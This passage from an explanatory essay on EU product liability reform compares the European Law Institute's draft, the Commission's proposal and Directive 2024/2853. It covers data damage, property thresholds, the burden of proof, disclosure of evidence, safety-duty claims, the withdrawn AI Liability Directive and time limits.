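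The Commission also defined damage as "material losses", meaning financial ones. The European Law Institute did not think the Commission meant to stop national courts from awarding money for pain and suffering, but it wanted the text to say that they still could. The final text requires compensation for non-material losses that result from a recognised harm, to the extent that national law allows it.

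### Lost photographs and leaked data

The ELI Draft treats damage to files as a harm in its own right. Suppose a faulty update wipes 20,000 family photographs from a laptop. If the owner has a backup, the loss is the cost of restoring the pictures, plus any loss from being without them in the meantime. If the owner can restore them for free and suffers no other loss, the owner gets no compensation.

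Without a backup, the owner could claim the cost of professional data recovery. If the photographs cannot be recovered, they probably had no market value and the loss is emotional. Koch and colleagues wanted to leave that kind of loss to national law. Wagner concludes that protecting private data will have very little practical effect, because owners can either restore the data or have suffered only a non-financial loss, which he places outside the Directive. Excluding non-financial loss seems too strict given the final rule on non-material losses, since a victim could still be compensated for the photographs in a country whose law covers sentimental loss.

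The negotiations also reduced the protection for data. The Commission Proposal excluded data only if the owner used it "exclusively" for professional purposes. The 2024 Directive drops that word for data but keeps it for physical property. If a defective charger destroys a laptop that a freelance designer uses for both work and private life, the designer can claim for the laptop but not for a photograph on it that also appears in a business portfolio.

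Leaks of personal or other data are the fourth harm in the ELI Draft. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, already lets people claim compensation from a business that decides how to use personal data (a controller) or handles it for someone else (a processor). Suppose, though, that a family keeps its medical records on a home storage device, and a flaw in the device lets a stranger copy them. The manufacturer never handled the records, so there may be no controller or processor to sue. The European Law Institute pointed out this gap when the Commission left leakage out of its proposal. The final text still protects data only against destruction and corruption, so the family would have to rely on national law and probably show that the manufacturer was at fault.

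### Damage to property

Member states disagreed about whether the 1985 Directive's €500 threshold for property damage was a minimum or a deductible, as Koch explained in the European Law Institute's newsletter. If a defective washing machine caused €700 of damage to a neighbour's furniture, the neighbour would receive €700 where the threshold was treated as a minimum and €200 where it was treated as a deductible. The neighbour would receive nothing for a €450 loss under either reading.

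Industry defended the €500 threshold as a counterweight to strict liability because it kept small claims out of court. Koch answered that no national tort law had anything similar and that €500 is worth more in some member states than in others. The ELI Draft added that people seldom sue over a few hundred euros, even where incomes are comparatively low. The Commission dropped the threshold, and the 2024 Directive does not restore it.

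The ELI Draft would also have compensated damage to business property, which the 1985 Directive excluded. It argued that the Court of Justice had rejected the idea that the Directive existed only to protect consumers. Wagner saw no good reason to treat businesses differently either, and regretted that they would still have to rely on varying national laws. The Commission kept the exclusion but limited it to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The European Law Institute accepted this as a political compromise, and the rule became law.

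The ELI asked the Commission to delete the rule that only natural persons can claim. In some member states, families commonly own their homes through a company. If a defective heater burns down such a house, the company cannot claim for the loss, even though nobody used the house for business. The final text retains the restriction.

Contract law has always governed damage to the defective product itself. When a component fails, however, it is hard to decide what counts as "the product". Under the ELI Draft, if a phone burns because of its battery, the owner can claim the phone's value from the battery's producer but not from the phone's producer. The Commission ruled out both claims.

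The ELI thought it would be absurd for compensation to depend on whether a defective component was bought separately or came with the product. Suppose a defective tyre bursts and causes €8,000 of damage to a car. The tyre manufacturer has to pay for the damage if the owner bought the tyre separately, but the owner has no claim against the tyre manufacturer under the directive if the tyre came with the car. The 2024 Directive keeps this distinction by excluding damage to a product caused by a component that the product's manufacturer installed or allowed someone else to install.

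### Objections over cost

Wider definitions of defect and damage make liability more expensive for manufacturers. The industry blog Project DisCo argued that a simple revision of the rules had turned into a threat to innovation, including in AI. Goyens of BEUC had already answered this kind of warning in the European Law Institute's newsletter. She wrote that critics had predicted a flood of cases and sharp rises in insurance premiums before the 1985 Directive, and that neither had followed. Her argument is stronger for physical goods than for software, since insurers have little experience of strict liability for programs sold on their own. The ELI Draft notes that producers can insure against claims for damage to business property, but does not estimate what the insurance would cost.

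The 1985 Directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for identical products with the same defect, at no less than 70 million ECU, the forerunner of the euro. Only Germany and Spain did so. The ELI Draft kept the option but questioned the need for it, because insurers in the other countries seemed to manage without a cap. The 2024 Directive abolishes it. Wagner was puzzled that industry apparently didn't resist the change. He suggested that the fears of the 1980s had proved unfounded, and that many of the goods in question now come from outside the EU, which gives European manufacturers less reason to defend the cap.

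## How a victim brings and proves a claim

The owner of the burnt smartphone in Koch's example cannot tell whether the battery, the firmware, an update or another company's app caused the fire. The manufacturer knows how it designed the device and may hold data on how it was running. The ELI wanted to ease the burden of proof for such victims without removing it. The EU gave victims broader access to the manufacturer's evidence than the ELI Draft proposed, but it did not adopt the ELI's plan for a second type of claim based on breaches of product safety law.

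### Early proposals on proof

Under the 1985 Directive, the victim already does not have to show which part of a finished product failed, but proof becomes harder when products from several companies work together, as in a smart home. In Guiding Principle 8, the ELI proposed that the victim should only have to show that the combination caused the damage and was therefore defective. Koch and colleagues limited this to companies that have contracts with each other and whose products form a "commercial and technological unit", a term from the 2019 expert group report. A court would identify such a unit by considering whether the companies market the products together, how far the products depend on each other technically, and how specific or exclusive the combination is. Every company that supplied part of the unit could then be liable for the whole loss.

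For devices that rely on data from outside sources, the ELI did not want victims to have to rule out faulty data as the cause. The producer would have to prove that faulty data was to blame and that nobody could reasonably expect the product to filter it out or cope with it.

BEUC wanted a much simpler rule. In the European Law Institute's newsletter, Goyens argued that victims should only have to prove that a product had caused them damage. Koch and colleagues were wary of reversing the burden of proof. They warned that a reversal "often equals determining the outcome", since a fact that the victim cannot prove may be just as hard for the defendant to disprove. They also warned that it could be unfair to people who suffer the same injury from a different technology and get no such help. They thought a reversal was easiest to justify when the defendant knows much more than the victim about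 what happened.

The European Law Institute suggested milder measures. A court could require the defendant to produce log files and, if the defendant failed to do so, presume that the files would have supported the victim. The law could also require manufacturers to record such data where feasible. For mass-produced goods, a record of earlier claims might reveal a pattern of defects.

### Article 9 of the ELI Draft

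The European Law Institute's draft directive leaves the basic burden of proof with the victim. Article 9 then requires member states to ensure that proving the defect and causation is not too onerous. They have to take at least four factors into account:

- the likelihood that the product at least contributed to the harm;
- the likelihood that the cause was either the product or something else attributable to the defendant;
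- the risk of a known defect, if it would be excessively difficult to prove that defect in the particular item;
- the defendant's better access to information about its own processes and to data from the product.

The wording on known defects reflects *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. The Court of Justice held that a device can count as defective if it belongs to a group with a potential defect, even if nobody has found the defect in that device.

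The draft leaves the method to member states, which could lower the standard of proof, introduce presumptions or give victims a right to information. It treats this as a matter of civil procedure, in which the EU should not interfere unless necessary. This respects national traditions, but the owner of the burnt phone might win in one country and lose in another on the same evidence.

Article 9 applies where the law requires a product to record data about its operation so that people can establish whether a risk exists or has materialised. If the product cannot do this, or the business that controls the data denies the victim reasonable access, the defendant has to disprove the defect or the causal link. The reasoning is that a business should not benefit from preventing an investigation.

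The burden of proof also shifts if the product breaks safety law or a binding standard that deals with the risk in question. Such a breach already makes the product defective, so the shift mainly helps the victim with causation. If the harm is typical of the danger the rule addresses, the defendant has to prove that the defect did not cause it.

The logging rule does not help the phone's owner if no law requires phones to keep the relevant data. The draft also gives courts no general power to order a defendant to hand over design documents, test results or customer complaints. Article 9 omits the proposed rule on commercial and technological units.

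### The Commission's disclosure orders and presumptions

A stated aim of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2022) was to ease the burden of proof in complex cases. Unlike the ELI, the Commission specified how to do this in the directive itself.

Under its proposal, a victim who had presented enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible could ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and could take measures to protect trade secrets.

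The victim still had the burden of proof, but the court would presume a defect in any of three situations:

- the defendant failed to disclose evidence as required;
- the product broke mandatory safety rules intended to protect against the risk of the damage that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

If the product was defective and the damage was typical of that defect, the court would also presume that the defect caused the damage. The defendant could rebut any of these presumptions.

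The Commission added a rule for cases in which technical or scientific complexity made it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both. The court would presume whichever was too difficult to prove if the victim showed, "on the basis of sufficiently relevant evidence", that the product had contributed to the damage and that a defect or causal link was likely.

### Objections from the ELI and industry

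The European Law Institute approved of the overall approach. It called the presumption against defendants who withhold evidence severe but thought it would make the right to disclosure effective. Its main reservation was that the Commission's wording seemed to cover only people who had already gone to court. Victims often need information earlier, to find out whom to sue and whether they are likely to win, so the ELI suggested extending disclosure to the period before a suit.

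The ELI found the rule on excessive difficulties unclear about whether proof had to be too difficult for the particular claimant or for anyone in that position. The standard of proof was also uncertain. The ELI reasoned that a probability of 51% would be enough if a defect merely had to be likely, but that in most jurisdictions the phrase "sufficiently relevant evidence" would require more.

Industry thought the rules helped claimants too much. In October 2023, as negotiations on the final text began, EuroCommerce (2023), which represents retailers and wholesalers, published a joint industry letter criticising the rules for a "de facto reversal of the burden of proof" and disproportionate disclosure. The letter warned that smaller companies would settle weak claims rather than fight them, and that lawyers and commercial litigation funders would benefit more than consumers.

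It is an exaggeration to call the whole scheme a "reversal", because a victim who cannot use a presumption still has to prove everything. The criticism is stronger in complex cases, where the manufacturer has to disprove a defect once the victim has shown that one is likely, even though the court has just accepted that the facts are extremely hard to establish. Koch and colleagues had identified the same problem with reversing the burden. The concern about settlements is also plausible, since a company has to pay to search its records before anyone knows whether its product was defective. The proportionality requirement can reduce that cost but not remove it.

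### The final rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) keeps the Commission's scheme but changes several details. A defendant who shows a need for evidence to counter the claim can now request it from the claimant. A phone manufacturer could ask for the remains of the device or a list of the apps on it.

Claimants also benefit because a court can order a party to present evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. According to a recital, a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it holds. This helps when the evidence is a vast quantity of raw log data. To protect trade secrets, courts can restrict access to documents and hearings or release redacted versions.

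The ELI had asked for victims to be able to obtain disclosure before suing, but the directive does not require countries to allow this. It leaves existing national rules on pre-trial disclosure unchanged. In countries without such rules, victims have to sue before they can use the new right to disclosure.

The final directive does more to address the European Law Institute's criticism of the standard of proof. Its rule on excessive difficulties drops the phrase "sufficiently relevant evidence" and the separate requirement to show that the product contributed to the damage. A recital contrasts the new standard with the "high degree of probability" that national law often requires. Claimants have to explain why proof is excessively difficult, but they do not have to prove that it is, and in AI cases they need not explain how the system works. However, the directive gives no percentage for "likely",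 and national courts will assess the difficulties case by case. The rule also applies only if the difficulties remain despite the disclosure of evidence.

The directive's position on logging is close to what the ELI proposed. Under one of its recitals, a product that lacks a legally required logging function breaches safety rules, so the court presumes that it is defective. Under the ELI Draft, the burden of proving causation could also have shifted for the same reason, whereas under the directive the victim needs a separate basis for presuming the causal link.

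### The rules applied to the burnt smartphone

Suppose the phone catches fire while charging and burns its owner's hand. The court would probably presume that the phone was defective, because this seems comparable to the directive's example of an obvious malfunction, a glass bottle that explodes during foreseeable use. It would probably also presume that the defect caused the injury, because burns are a typical result of such a defect. The owner would not have to find out whether the battery, the firmware or an official update caused the fire, because the manufacturer is responsible for all three.

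The manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption by proving that another company's app had overworked the processor, but this might not be enough. Courts assessing a phone's safety have to consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, and people can reasonably expect a phone to slow down or switch off before an app sets it alight. If the phone was safe in this respect, the owner would have to sue the app's developer and show that the app was defective.

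The case is harder if the fire destroyed the bedroom and nobody knows whether it started in the phone, because the owner cannot point to an obvious malfunction. The owner could present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a fire investigator's report, and then request test results, temperature data and records of similar incidents from the manufacturer. If the manufacturer withheld them, the court would presume that the phone was defective, but the owner would still have to link the defect to the fire. If the manufacturer disclosed everything and the experts could not establish the cause, the owner could argue that proving the claim was excessively difficult and try to show that a defect in the phone was a likely cause.

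### A second claim for breach of safety duties

Chapter III of the European Law Institute's draft would have given a separate claim to victims whose loss falls outside strict liability, or who want to sue a business that is not strictly liable. Koch and colleagues had first outlined this claim in the Consultation Response. The claim was against businesses that break product safety or market surveillance law, for example by failing to monitor a product after sale or to recall it when necessary. National laws already deal with such failures in different ways, but the ELI wanted one set of rules for the whole EU.

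A victim harmed by a defective product could claim under Chapter III if three conditions were met:

1. The business breached an obligation under one of the laws listed in an annex.
2. One of the specific purposes of that obligation is to prevent the type of harm that the victim suffered.
3. The breach specifically increased the risk of such harm, and the risk materialised.

The ELI illustrates these limits with an electric scooter that its producer recalls because of a fault in the speed control. A shop ignores the recall and keeps selling the scooter. A customer who then buys one and is injured because it goes too fast can sue the shop. If the battery catches fire instead and damages the customer's property, the shop is not liable under Chapter III, because the recall did not concern the battery.

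An online marketplace could likewise be liable if it ignored an authority's order to remove a listing for an unsafe product. The claim could also succeed against a producer that has a defence to strict liability. For example, if mandatory rules caused the defect, the producer could still be liable for doing nothing once the danger became known.

The chapter comes close to fault-based liability, although it does not mention fault. A business can escape liability by proving that the harm would have happened anyway, or that an obstacle beyond its control kept it from complying. It also has to prove that it met its obligations. The drafters thought this burden fair because a victim can hardly prove that a producer failed to monitor its products, whereas the producer should have records of its monitoring.

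Chapter III would also have covered pure economic loss, which strict liability excludes. The ELI's example is a security gap in software that lets thieves steal virtual currency. The victim has suffered no injury or property damage, but could recover the money if the breached obligation was specifically intended to prevent that kind of loss.

### The alternative to the AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, covered claims under national law in which the victim has to prove fault. According to the Commission, the directive would have made it easier to obtain information and prove a case where certain AI systems were involved in causing damage.

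The European Law Institute questioned the need for "an extremely complex set of provisions specifically for AI" when other technologies can be just as opaque. It proposed adding Chapter III to the product liability directive instead, so that the same rules applied to every technology. Koch and colleagues had similarly asked why the victim of a self-driving car should have an easier claim than the victim of an ordinary one.

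The ELI illustrated how Chapter III would apply to AI with the example of a credit-scoring system that rejects an unusually high number of creditworthy customers. It turns out that 30% of the employees who normally handle such decisions struggle to understand the system's limitations and fail to intervene when they should. The draft AI Act required effective human oversight and obliged the producer to correct such problems. If the producer did not, a rejected customer who could prove causation might recover the financial loss.

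Chapter III may not cover this example, because it applies only to defective products and the ELI Draft defines a defect as a lack of safety. A court would have to accept that a system is unsafe because it wrongly refuses loans. It would also have to find that preventing financial loss is a specific purpose of the rules on human oversight, which mainly concern health, safety and fundamental rights. The ELI acknowledged that lawmakers could extend the claim to harms such as discrimination, but that would be a further policy choice.

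In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The 2024 Directive has no equivalent of Chapter III and does not cover pure economic loss. People injured by an AI system can use its rules on disclosure and presumptions, but the rejected loan applicant still depends on other laws, mostly national ones. The injured scooter rider can hold the manufacturer strictly liable, but would normally have to rely on national law to sue the shop for ignoring the recall.

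### Time limits

Victims have three years to sue from the time they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the liable business. The ELI did not object to this rule, but it objected to the 1985 Directive's ten-year limit because it extinguishes the claim, whereas in most national tort laws the passage of time only gives the defendant a defence. The European Court of Human Rights had also found in *Howald Moor* (2014) that an absolute ten-year limit was too short for injuries that take longer to appear. The ELI Draft therefore had no upper time limit for death and personal injury, and its ten-year period for other harm generally restarted with each authorised update. The Commission proposed 15 years for injuries that are slow to emerge, which the ELI doubted was enough. The European Union settled on 25 years for these injuries but kept the ten-year limit for everything else,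 and an update restarts the period only if it substantially modifies the product. If a phone reaches the market in 2027 and a routine update in 2036 causes a fire in 2038, the owner can no longer claim for the burnt furniture under the new directive.
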